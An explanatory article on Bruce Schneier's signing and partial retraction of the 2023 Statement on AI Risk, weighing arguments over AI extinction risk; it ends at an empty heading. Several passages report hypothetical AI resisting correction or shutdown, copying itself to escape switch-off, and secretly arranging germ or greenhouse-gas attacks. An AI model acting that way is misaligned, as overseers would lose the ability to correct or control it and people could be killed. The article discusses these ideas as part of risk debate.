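# Bruce Schneier and the 2023 Statement on AI Extinction Risk

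## What the statement said and why Schneier signed it

Bruce Schneier is an American cryptographer and security writer who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, a school of public policy. In the last days of May 2023, he signed a one-sentence statement about the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale AI risks, released the statement on 30 May with hundreds of signatures. On 1 June, Schneier wrote on his blog that he did not think AI posed a risk of extinction. He explained that he had paid attention to the wrong part of the sentence when he signed it.

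Schneier accepts that AI carries catastrophic risk, which is the chance of harm that people could survive, on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. He denies that it carries extinction risk, which is the chance that every human dies.

People who worried in public about AI in 2023 fell roughly into two camps. The safety camp, which includes the Center for AI Safety, mainly worries that advanced AI could escape human control or cause extinction, while the ethics camp mainly worries about the harm AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour and concentrated power. Geoff Schaefer, the head of responsible AI at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, drew a similar line in InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement* and thought the rivalry unhelpful. Elizabeth Renieris, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, gave a typical ethics-camp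 view in the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, saying she worried more about unfair automated decisions, misinformation and growing inequality. Schneier doesn't fit neatly into either camp, because he takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously and also shares many of the ethics camp's complaints about power.

### The sentence and its signers

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It contains no probability, date, explanation of how extinction would happen, or proposed law.

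The Center explained in a short preamble that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were already discussing many risks from AI, but that people still found it hard to speak up about the most severe ones. It wanted to make that easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared the concern, meaning that each of them would know about the others and know that the others knew too.

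David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who initiated the statement, later described the same obstacle to a Canadian parliamentary committee. He said that for most of his time in the field, extinction from AI had been a taboo topic, and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, the New York Times report on the release, Roose (2023) writes that the organisers first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to talk freely about AI's dangers. It then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private.

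Roose put the number of signers at more than 350. They included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, also signed. The third winner that year, Yann LeCun of Meta, did not, and neither did anyone from Meta's leadership. Signers from outside AI research included the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer, a former president of Estonia and the musician Grimes. Other security researchers besides Schneier signed, including Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, and Dawn Song, whom the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes as the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy. A week later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reported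 signers from more than two dozen countries.

The Center for AI Safety verified each signer by email or through personal contact. People who signed online had to click a link sent to their address, and anyone who clicked too late saw a page on which the Center apologised and explained that the step protected "signatory integrity". This was a sensible guard against forged names, but it could not show how a signer had understood the sentence.

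### Why it was so short

Two months earlier another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of the largest AI models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few worked at the leading AI companies. Hendrycks concluded from this that the Center's statement should be short. He told Roose that the Center had not wanted to push a menu of thirty possible interventions, which would dilute the message. He told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that with a longer text "people might object to small details."

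The approach worked, at least for collecting signatures. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, but he signed this statement, which had less nuance and did not call for a pause. Worley (2023) noted in *Statement on AI Risk* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had declined to sign the pause letter, also signed. Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic writers on extinction risk, and he and Altman disagree about nearly everything that should be done about it. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, argued that every added claim gives some desirable signer a reason to refuse.

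Meyer, who writes for Fortune, argued that a statement without concrete measures suited the company heads because it played up the power of their technology and left their future options open. In Meyer's view, it also drew attention to distant risks and away from propaganda and bias, which people could already observe.

The statement was so short that each signer had to supply part of its meaning, another drawback that became visible only when signers explained themselves. Meyer asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben why he had signed, given that AI might compete with climate change for attention. McKibben answered that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and that he always hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time. That is a good reason to sign, but it leaves open whether McKibben thinks AI could kill everyone.

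### Schneier's account of signing

Schneier begins *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* by saying that the news coverage surprised him. He quotes the New York Times and BBC headlines, both of which contain the word "extinction", and then objects: "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He thinks the risk from AI is like the risk from pandemics and nuclear war, which people should take seriously without panicking. He adds that this is what he had thought the statement said.

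To show where this understanding came from, Schneier quotes a keynote he gave on 25 April 2023 at the RSA Conference, a large annual meeting of the computer security industry. The transcript, which he published in May as *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2023), is mostly about government. Trade reporters also focused on that theme. SiliconANGLE titled its report *Bruce Schneier's plan to reinvent democracy* (2023), and Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC* (2023) gives the key message as a need to overhaul democracy with modern technology.

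In the keynote, Schneier argues that what is best for a small group is often bad for everyone else, and that the rich and powerful have become very good at exploiting gaps in the rules. He calls this hacking even when no computer is involved, and includes gerrymandering and the use of tax loopholes. He adds that governments mostly react to harm after it happens, which was tolerable when technology let one person do only so much damage. For aircraft and medicines, they already forbid whatever they have not approved. Schneier doubts that even this precaution is enough once a large share of jobs carry as much potential for damage as a pilot's, because a single breach of the rules could then affect the whole world.

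This argument treats AI as one of several dangerous technologies, alongside the internet, synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and nuclear weapons. It also treats AI as a tool that would "supercharge hacking" by finding loopholes faster than people can. The passage Schneier quotes in the blog post warns of "catastrophic consequences for society" caused by bad incentives and hacking. It doesn't require an AI system that turns against humanity or imply that nobody would survive.

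Schneier writes that, with that list in mind, he read the Center's sentence and thought he would put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket". He reasoned that the world could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He seems to have thought the world was doing little about future pandemics, so calling for equal effort on AI would commit a signer to very little. He then concedes the mistake: "Clearly I should have focused on the word 'extinction,' and not the relative comparisons." He goes on to explain why he rejects the extinction framing, quoting with agreement an essay by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, and ends by resolving not to sign group statements.

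Only Schneier can know what he was thinking when he signed, but the earlier record fits his account. He made the comparison in the keynote five weeks before the statement, so he did not invent it afterwards to escape embarrassment. In his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, he had already called himself "less worried about AI". The main difficulty with his account is that "extinction" is the fifth word of a very short text and hard to miss. Still, people do skim a sentence when they already agree with what they expect it to say, and Schneier had made a similar comparison in the keynote.

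### Two ways to read 22 words

On one reading, a signer affirms that AI may cause human extinction and that preventing this deserves high priority. This reading rests on the phrase "the risk of extinction from AI". Extinction is the only danger from AI that the statement mentions and calls for mitigating, and the phrase presupposes that the risk exists. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one percent can easily sign, but someone who puts it at zero would be asking the world to reduce a risk they believe does not exist.

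Schneier read the statement the other way, as affirming that AI is a danger of the same order as pandemics and nuclear war. This reading emphasizes the phrase "alongside other societal-scale risks". The word "other" groups AI with the two examples, and "societal-scale" is milder than "extinction". Humanity has survived every pandemic so far, so a reader who judges the danger of AI by these examples will conclude that it is terrible but survivable.

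Read strictly, the sentence favours the extinction reading. It makes AI extinction risk a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without claiming that the risks are equally large or similar in kind. Schneier kept the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war but overlooked that the AI risk being compared was extinction.

But the surrounding material was less clear than the sentence. The Center's preamble does not use the word "extinction" and refers only to AI's "most severe risks". The disaster scenarios the BBC listed from the Center's website included misinformation that destabilises society, power concentrated in a few hands, and people growing dependent on machines. None of these would directly kill everyone. In the press release, Hendrycks called for the same level of effort against future AI as the world had made against nuclear war, which is close to Schneier's thought about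 pandemics.

Still, there is little doubt about what the organisers meant. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports that Hendrycks told the Australian broadcaster ABC that "AI poses serious risks of human extinction". The Center for AI Safety's press release presented the signers as a coalition establishing extinction risk from advanced future AI as one of the world's most important problems. Two years later, the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* still described the 2023 letter as "acknowledging AI extinction risks".

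The press release, titled "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", combines both readings. It also goes a little further than the statement, because "on scale with" compares the size of the dangers and the statement compared only their priority. The two headlines that surprised Schneier use only the extinction reading. The New York Times ran "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", and the BBC ran "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn". Both headlines leave out pandemics and nuclear war, the part Schneier had signed for, although both articles quote the full statement and Roose's opening paragraph in the Times includes the comparison. The headlines were fair summaries of the statement but did not reflect why Schneier signed it, which the newspapers had no way of knowing.

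### The name on the list

Schneier's post amounts to a public correction, but he does not ask in it for his name to be taken off the list. His only later addition, dated 9 September, gives the source of a quotation. There is no known public record of Schneier asking the Center to remove him, or of the Center refusing.

Schneier's name was still on the Center for AI Safety's list in a copy from October 2024, sixteen months after the post. He appears about a hundred places down, under "Other Notable Figures", as "Bruce Schneier, Lecturer, Harvard Kennedy School", with no note about his objection. A copy of the page from January 2026 displays only the first fifty signers, so it does not show whether he was still on the list.

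## Schneier's arguments against the extinction framing, and the replies

In his blog post, Schneier supports his denial that AI poses an extinction risk mainly by quoting two passages from the essay by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan and part of his own 2018 book, which in turn quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He makes no direct argument that AI could not kill everyone. The quotations give good reasons to worry about other dangers first, but much weaker reasons to think that AI carries no extinction risk.

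### Present harms before distant ones

On 30 May, the day the statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, disputed its claim about priorities. Lazar is a philosopher, Narayanan studies the effects of AI, and Howard works at the AI research group fast.ai. They allow that recent progress may have raised the chance of some future system wiping out humanity. Their main argument runs roughly like this:

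1. A global priority should be urgent as well as important.
2. Runaway AI, meaning an AI system that acts on its own against human interests and that people cannot stop, is a way off. It would take a scientific advance that nobody can anticipate.
3. Existing AI already does concentrated harm, and people can start reducing that harm now.
4. So the harms AI does now should come first.

Lazar and colleagues think that most of the signers do not expect runaway AI from existing systems or their immediate successors, since that belief would demand drastic action. A company head who thought these systems might kill everyone ought to shut down the data centres and hand everything over to national governments. Researchers who thought so ought to stop trying to make the systems safe and call for their elimination.

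Lazar and colleagues also object to the statement's focus on AI acting alone. They argue that a "rogue human" with AI's help could probably do the same harm as a rogue AI, and much sooner. In their reading of history, the worst dangers of technology come from people who use it to gather wealth and power, and the company heads who signed are very well placed to do that. These executives have also called for regulation of future rogue AI, in forms that Lazar and colleagues think would strengthen the executives' hold on the industry. The essay ends with a call for less talk about what to fear and more about what to do, including asking whether a democratic majority anywhere wants "god-like" AI at all.

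Schneier endorses only part of this. He quotes the passage saying that most signers believe runaway AI is a way off, and says he agrees with it. He also agrees with the next passage, which gives more weight to urgent risks because AI already does harm, will worsen inequality and will help "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations" to undermine freedom. He does not quote the passages about rogue humans, closing data centres, or company heads who would gain from regulation. He may well agree with them, since he made similar complaints about the rich and powerful in his RSA keynote. But he doesn't accuse his fellow signers of self-interest in the post.

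Soroush Pour, a technologist who had taken a sabbatical to study extinction risk, published a reply to the essay on 1 June. Pour first argues that people can recover from inequality or concentrated power, but not from extinction. This is a fair answer to the essay's claim that other AI risks are "as important". It doesn't settle how urgent extinction risk is, because work to prevent even an irreversible disaster can wait if the disaster is two centuries away.

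So Pour also has to argue that the danger is near. Pour cites forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Hassabis expected it within a decade and Hinton within twenty years. These forecasts predict when AI will be that capable, not when it will escape control, and twenty years might still count as "a way off". Pour adds that a problem this hard needs an early start, which seems right if the forecasts are anywhere near correct.

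The premise about an unforeseeable advance has another weakness. If nobody can anticipate the advance, nobody can be confident that it is far away.

Pour responds to the point about closing the data centres by arguing that one company acting alone would achieve little, because a less careful competitor would take the lead. Pour instead wants an international arrangement modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. This argument explains how a company head could sincerely fear extinction and still keep building, although it is also a very convenient belief for them. Pour also defends the signers' sincerity by pointing out that Hinton gave up a well-paid job at Google. That is good evidence about Hinton, but the worry about regulation remains, because a rule can entrench the largest companies even if their leaders are sincere.

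The point about rogue humans resembles a broader argument that Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. It holds that AI threatens humanity only through human recklessness, malice or bad judgement, and that because society already has reason to reduce those failings, it has little need to study AI takeover separately. Swoboda and colleagues reply that studying takeover may be how people find out which failings matter most. They add that if every careless decision counts as frailty, then frailty causes every technological disaster, and the argument no longer gives any guidance. Lazar and colleagues mostly avoid this objection because they want extreme risks to remain part of the discussion without dominating it.

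Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is a separate, empirical question. Lazar and colleagues only rank the dangers. Someone could accept their whole argument and still think that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, so the argument can't support Schneier's denial.

### Old risks in new machines

The book passage comes from *Click here to kill everybody*, Schneier's 2018 book about the security of computers built into everyday objects, written before chatbots made AI a common topic. In the passage he treats fear of AI as "a mirror of our own society" more than a sign of what is coming. He argues that AI and intelligent robots are the culmination of machine learning, automation and autonomy, and that the security risks of those technologies are already here. Most of the dangers of a driverless car already exist in an internet-connected car with a driver, and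 most of the dangers of a robot soldier already exist in autonomous weapons. The passage implies that AI needs no special category of fear.

This argument works well for the risks Schneier had in mind. If an attacker can disable a car's brakes over the internet, whether a person or a computer was steering matters little to the passengers. The passage is also less reassuring than it first sounds, because he says the existing risks are growing as the technologies become more powerful and more common.

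The weakness in this argument is the word "most", because people in the safety camp worry mainly about the rest. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual reasoning. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI system to do, so a capable system may pursue a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged. The system may therefore resist when people try to correct it or switch it off, and if it is far more capable than they are, it may succeed. Every step of this reasoning is open to doubt, but the comparison with a connected car doesn't answer it, because a car with a driver has nothing like this problem.

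### Brooks and the grumpy machines

Schneier's book passage then uses a remark by Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. The remark comes from an essay on seven mistakes that lead people to bad predictions about AI (Brooks, 2017). It belongs to the sixth, which he calls "Hollywood scenarios". Film-makers often add one astonishing invention to an otherwise unchanged world. In *Blade Runner*, for example, a detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot who is almost indistinguishable from a human.

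Brooks thinks many AI researchers make the same mistake. They overlook that technologies develop alongside each other, so by the time anyone can build a superintelligent machine that wants to get rid of us, the world will have had long experience with lesser ones. He expects arrogant and unpleasant machines to come first, then what he calls "the really grumpy machines", and then more intelligent and belligerent ones, all before any murderous ones. People will adjust both the machines and the world along the way. He doesn't promise that this will go smoothly, but he says the challenges will be less sudden than many people think.

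Schneier concludes more broadly that we will see "any new security risks coming long before they get here". This is comforting only if dangerous abilities arrive gradually, the milder versions are recognisable as warnings, and people act on them in time.

Brooks's own essay gives some reason to doubt that advanced AI will arrive gradually. He writes that deep learning, the technique behind AI's recent success, took thirty years to develop and that no one saw it coming. He also reported in 2017 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. AI models now write and repair far longer programs. The intermediate steps were public, which fits Brooks's picture of machines improving in plain view. But he had expected AI to take much longer than most people in the field thought, and this skill did not take that long.

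Recognising the warning may be harder still. Brooks's sequence of bad-tempered machines fits a machine that dislikes people much better than one that is polite, useful and pursuing the wrong goal. Brooks rejects that second possibility elsewhere in the essay, arguing that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. Perhaps it would, but it could understand that people object without caring. Swoboda and colleagues add that new abilities in AI models have often surprised their developers, and that the tools for looking inside a model can produce plausible but wrong explanations.

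Swoboda and colleagues examine an argument similar to Brooks's, which they call Checkpoints for Intervention. It holds that humanity will pass several points at which it can stop a dangerous AI system, starting with the choice of whether to build it. They doubt that late checkpoints, such as switching off a superintelligence, would work, because it could foresee the attempt and copy itself elsewhere. Brooks would probably call this an appeal to magic. Another of the seven mistakes he lists is to grant an imaginary technology unlimited powers, which makes the argument impossible to refute.

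The early checkpoints don't raise that problem, and the evidence there is about how people behave. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading AI company joined the pause the Future of Life Institute had asked for. The companies may have thought the warning was wrong. But if no company will slow down until every competitor is convinced, an early warning may change nothing. Schneier himself had argued in the RSA keynote that governments mostly react after the harm is done, which fits poorly with his confidence in advance notice.

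### What Schneier does fear

Schneier ends his argument by saying that AI and robots do worry him because they act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to class breaks. A class break is a security flaw that lets an attacker defeat every system of one kind at once. His short 2017 essay *Class Breaks* explains the idea with door locks. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but an attacker who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can make one card that opens every room, then publish the method so that unskilled people can use it. If the locks are online, the attacker could open them all at once from another country.

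Schneier compares the change to the difference between burglaries, which hit a few houses each year, and floods, which hit the whole neighbourhood or nobody. Suppose each car in a fleet of 2.2 million has a one in 1,000 chance of being disabled in a given year. If thieves attack the cars one by one, about 2,200 fail each year, and the total hardly varies. If all the cars share one flaw, and each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that somebody exploits it, the average is still 2,200 a year, but in almost every year no cars fail, and in the rare year when somebody exploits the flaw, all 2.2 million fail together. Schneier says driverless cars will be much safer than ordinary ones "until suddenly they're not", since a long record without failures is weak evidence of safety.

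The size of that fleet comes from a real case. *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* (UC San Diego, 2026) describes an anti-theft device that car dealers, mostly in Southern California, had fitted since 2017. All the devices used the same secret key. Once the researchers had worked it out, they could unlock any of at least 2.2 million cars and prevent a parked one from starting. However, an attacker had to be within about five yards of the car, so nobody could have stopped the whole fleet at once.

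Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) describes an attack without that limit. Researchers at Kaspersky, which sells security products, started with a flaw in a contractor's public web application, then used weak passwords and a badly configured firewall to reach the system that one manufacturer used to communicate with its cars. From there they could install altered software in the vehicles. Kaspersky says an attacker could have shifted gears or turned off the engine while someone was driving, and that the flaw exposed all of the manufacturer's connected vehicles.

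A malicious attacker with that access could have killed a great many people in a few minutes, a catastrophe that nearly everyone on Earth would have survived. Neither attack needed AI, which supports Schneier's point about old risks. AI could make such attacks worse by finding flaws faster, and a fleet that runs on copies of one driving program gives an attacker another shared weakness to exploit. But class breaks don't clearly show that the danger is limited. Swoboda and colleagues include unknown software flaws in power grids and military networks among the things a superintelligence could use. Schneier and the safety camp may be worried about the same weaknesses but different attackers.

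The anti-theft device also shows that a repair can be slow even after an early warning. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, report that they told the maker about the flaw on 21 January 2025. The maker took first steps soon afterwards but released the full repair only on 20 July 2026, almost eighteen months after the warning. Each owner then had to install it, and many didn't know that their car contained the device. The warning was clear, the fault was well understood and a known company was responsible for fixing it, whereas a warning about AI in general would have none of those advantages.

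### Whether nuclear war is the right comparison

In his comparison, Schneier assumes that people could survive both nuclear war and AI. A commenter on LessWrong agreed about nuclear war but argued that it doesn't belong alongside the risk from AI, because AI can cause extinction and nuclear war cannot.

The commenter is probably right that nuclear war would not cause human extinction, though "cannot" is too strong. Ladish's *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* puts the chance of extinction from a full-scale exchange between the major powers below 1%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* calls the question debatable and notes that nobody could know for certain without fighting the war. A war that humanity survived could still be catastrophic. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reports on a study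 in which the worst case left five billion people at risk of starving to death.

The objection doesn't apply to the statement, which compares only priorities, but it does weaken Schneier's use of the comparison. People disagree about whether AI is like nuclear war in being survivable, and grouping the two together doesn't help settle that.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, which is known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to settle the question more directly. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he describes how he and two colleagues started with a hypothesis close to Schneier's view, that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread for AI to kill them all. They then looked for ways to disprove it.

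Even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably live. The team found diseases more worrying. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought a combination of germs could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and the AI system would then have to find and kill the isolated communities. An AI system could also secretly arrange the production of a few hundred million tons of extremely strong greenhouse gases, enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable.

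To succeed, the system would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical equipment, persuade people to help and hide it, and keep working after society collapsed. Vermeer concludes that this would be immensely hard but that it is "not absurd" to think it could happen. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the task would be less difficult once humans had permanently lost control, because the AI system would then have unlimited time. That is a sensible point about the last stage of the scenario, but it assumes the loss of control, which is the most disputed part.

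### Denial, doubt and expected deaths

Vermeer's result leaves plenty of room for doubt about extinction, but Schneier went further and said that AI poses no extinction risk. Weak evidence is enough to justify doubt, but his claim needs a reason to think that extinction can't happen or that the chance is too small to count. Schneier's arguments suggest that the danger is distant, continuous with older dangers and likely to come with warning, but a danger could be all of these and still have a real chance of killing everyone.

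Even a small chance can be reason enough to sign the statement. As an illustration, with an invented probability, suppose that AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths

Expected deaths are an average of the deaths in each possible outcome, weighted by probability. In this example either everyone dies or nobody does, so 80 million is not a possible death toll. Still, someone who was 99% sure that humanity would survive could reasonably call the risk a global priority because of that figure.

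In ordinary speech, "it poses no risk" often means that the risk is too small to bother with, and Schneier may have meant only that. He gives no probability. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, the same calculation would give 8,000 expected deaths, and many people would then put pandemics first.

People who accept this simple arithmetic can still disagree about nearly everything else, including the probability, which nobody knows. Vermeer reports that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, or between zero and 800 million expected deaths. He doubts that such forecasts are much use for policy.

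Even a one-in-ten-billion chance of extinction comes to almost one expected death, and the total can become enormous again if one counts all the people who might live in the future. Some people accept this, while others take it as a sign that multiplying probabilities by deaths breaks down at the extremes. That objection has little force at 1%, since people routinely insure their houses against less likely disasters.

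Counting only deaths is also awkward for the safety camp, because it can rank a catastrophe that humanity would survive above extinction. A 2% chance of a nuclear war that killed five billion people would mean 100 million expected deaths, more than the 80 million from AI in the illustration. Ranking extinction higher requires giving extra weight to its permanence, as Pour does, and philosophers disagree about how much the loss of people who would never be born should count.

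Finally, the 80 million figure measures the danger, not the value of any particular response. A policy that cut the chance from 1% to 0.9% would prevent 8 million expected deaths, and one would have to weigh that against the policy's drawbacks. Vermeer makes this sort of argument against halting AI development, saying people would lose benefits they care about in order to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. But Vermeer recommends spending on AI safety research even to people who don't believe in the extinction risk, since the same precautions would also reduce smaller and likelier harms.

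## How the two camps reacted, and what surveys and experiments show

Schneier's post drew few public replies, mostly from readers of his blog, while the statement drew far more, from both camps. Researchers have since studied why people sign such letters, how likely AI experts think extinction is, and whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other worries.

### Replies to Schneier

On LessWrong, a commenter reported that Schneier had posted "something like a retraction". This is a fair description, since Schneier corrected the impression his signature gave but left his name on the list. Another commenter took the post as support for their own argument that surveying the signers on the likelihood of each risk would have more impact than a petition. This commenter also wanted a note identifying signers who had taken research money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds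 much AI safety work, or from similar donors.

A survey asking for the probability of extinction would probably have prevented Schneier's mistake, because he could hardly have answered it without noticing the word "extinction". But fewer famous people might have taken part, and a wide range of estimates makes a weaker headline than a single statement that everyone signed.

A third commenter had written on the day of the release that none of the 350 prominent signers could deny having said that AI could cause extinction. The commenter later added that this might not be true, and that signers "retain ways of backing out". The correction doesn't mention Schneier, so it is unclear whether his post prompted it.

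The commenter who defended the statement's brevity as a way to win signers had helped run an earlier petition asking the New York Times not to publish a pseudonymous blogger's real name. The commenter said that petition had attracted more prominent signers because its organisers stayed out of wider quarrels about the newspaper.

Schneier's post has 51 comments. One reader told him he had been "caught in a soundbite", and several thought he still took AI too seriously. One of these objected that pandemics and nuclear war are threats, while machine learning is only a tool that people might misuse. This is a reasonable complaint about Schneier's grouping of "pandemics, nuclear weapons, AI", but it doesn't apply to the statement, which compares pandemics with the risk of extinction from AI rather than with AI itself. Another reader thought the comparison understated the danger, because software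 that replaces workers could spread around the world quickly and leave people unable to buy food. Someone else called AI a distraction from climate change.

Schneier also recommended Kieran Healy's writing on the statement and David Chapman's on "scary AI". No known reply from the ethics camp names Schneier.

### Praise and criticism of the statement

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news from the safety camp's point of view, welcomed the statement in *AI 14 a very good sentence*. He was pleased that the New York Times and CNN had "put the focus squarely on exactly the right thing", by which he meant extinction. Schneier had objected to the same emphasis in the headlines.

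The ethics camp mostly objected that the statement focused on the wrong danger. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at the University of Sheffield, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one." Sharkey pointed instead to systems used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance that are inaccurate and biased against women and people of colour. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias in AI, criticised the attention given to AI acting on its own, especially from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies".

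This criticism continued into 2025. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, telling a conference that November that "AI is already killing us today", through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power. In *AI Risks* (2023), Schneier wrote about the "deeply divided factions" behind public warnings on AI.

Four AI researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, made the fullest case against the statement in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so the dispute was not simply between academics and companies. The researchers accept that a superintelligent AI system could in principle cause extinction, but they think it very unlikely. They argue that in nature one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment,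 and that AI does none of these at present. AI also depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, and people could intervene at many points before that.

The argument about dependence is sensible for a system that plans ahead and acts to preserve itself, but less helpful against one that triggers a disaster regardless of whether it would survive. The comparison with nature is weaker still, because AI could use methods that no animal has. For instance, AI would not need to compete with people or hunt them to use the engineered germs that Vermeer's team considered.

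Richards and colleagues also compare the case for the statement to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes the risk outweigh everything else. They note that people don't reason this way about asteroids. A large one could end the species, yet governments spend little on the danger because it is so unlikely.

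Richards and colleagues also think that making extinction a global priority necessarily takes attention from other harms, because governments pass a limited number of laws each year and researchers can study only so many problems. This is the distraction claim, which Lazar and colleagues had largely left aside. The best example Richards and colleagues give is openly released AI models. A government worried about runaway AI might restrict such releases, but the restriction could make AI companies less transparent and help the largest ones become monopolies. In this case, reducing extinction risk conflicts directly with preventing other harms, and more money or attention would not remove the conflict.

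Hendrycks, the Center's director, had already answered this criticism in general terms. He called bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponisation important and urgent risks, and said that societies can manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" In the Center for AI Safety's press release, he also asked governments to confront extinction risk while dealing with immediate harms. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the statement dismissed present harms, but it doesn't address the example of open models, where a government has to choose.

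In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price defended the safety camp differently, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers thought the real risk was nearer 1 in 100.

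For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is:

3 ÷ (100,000 × 365) ≈ 1 in 12 million flights

Price rounds this to 1 in 10 million and treats it as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. The figure doesn't apply neatly to AI, since airlines take their risk millions of times a year and humanity might face the AI risk only once. But the principle still challenges Schneier's denial. On Price's view, setting extinction aside requires a much stronger case than keeping it on the agenda.

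Price also considers the objection that this principle would forbid almost anything, because somebody can always imagine a large enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". His reply depends on how much we can trust the people giving those probabilities.

### What a signature reveals

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined whether people who signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 shared the same belief. They report in *Why They're Worried* (2023) that they emailed 143 early signers, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. They asked why each person had signed and how far they agreed with the text.

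Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer, who stayed anonymous, "didn't read it all". Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, expressed the most common view when he said that nobody agrees with everything in such a letter but that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

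They all signed because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Some also hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. These are sensible reasons, but a reader could not have guessed them from the list.

The study is small, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge its bias. About a quarter of the people they emailed responded, they contacted extra signers at MIT because those emails were sure to arrive, and people with unusual reasons for signing may have been more willing to talk. The results can't be used to estimate what share of all signers disagreed with the letter.

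The study concerns the pause letter, which made many claims, so a signer could reject several and still support the rest. The Center's statement made only one claim, which leaves much less room for partial agreement. Most interviewees who objected to parts of the letter knew they disagreed when they signed, whereas Schneier says he misread the statement. The study makes his case look less odd because it shows that some careful experts sign texts that don't match their beliefs, but it gives no reason to think that many others misread the statement as he did.

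### What AI researchers expect

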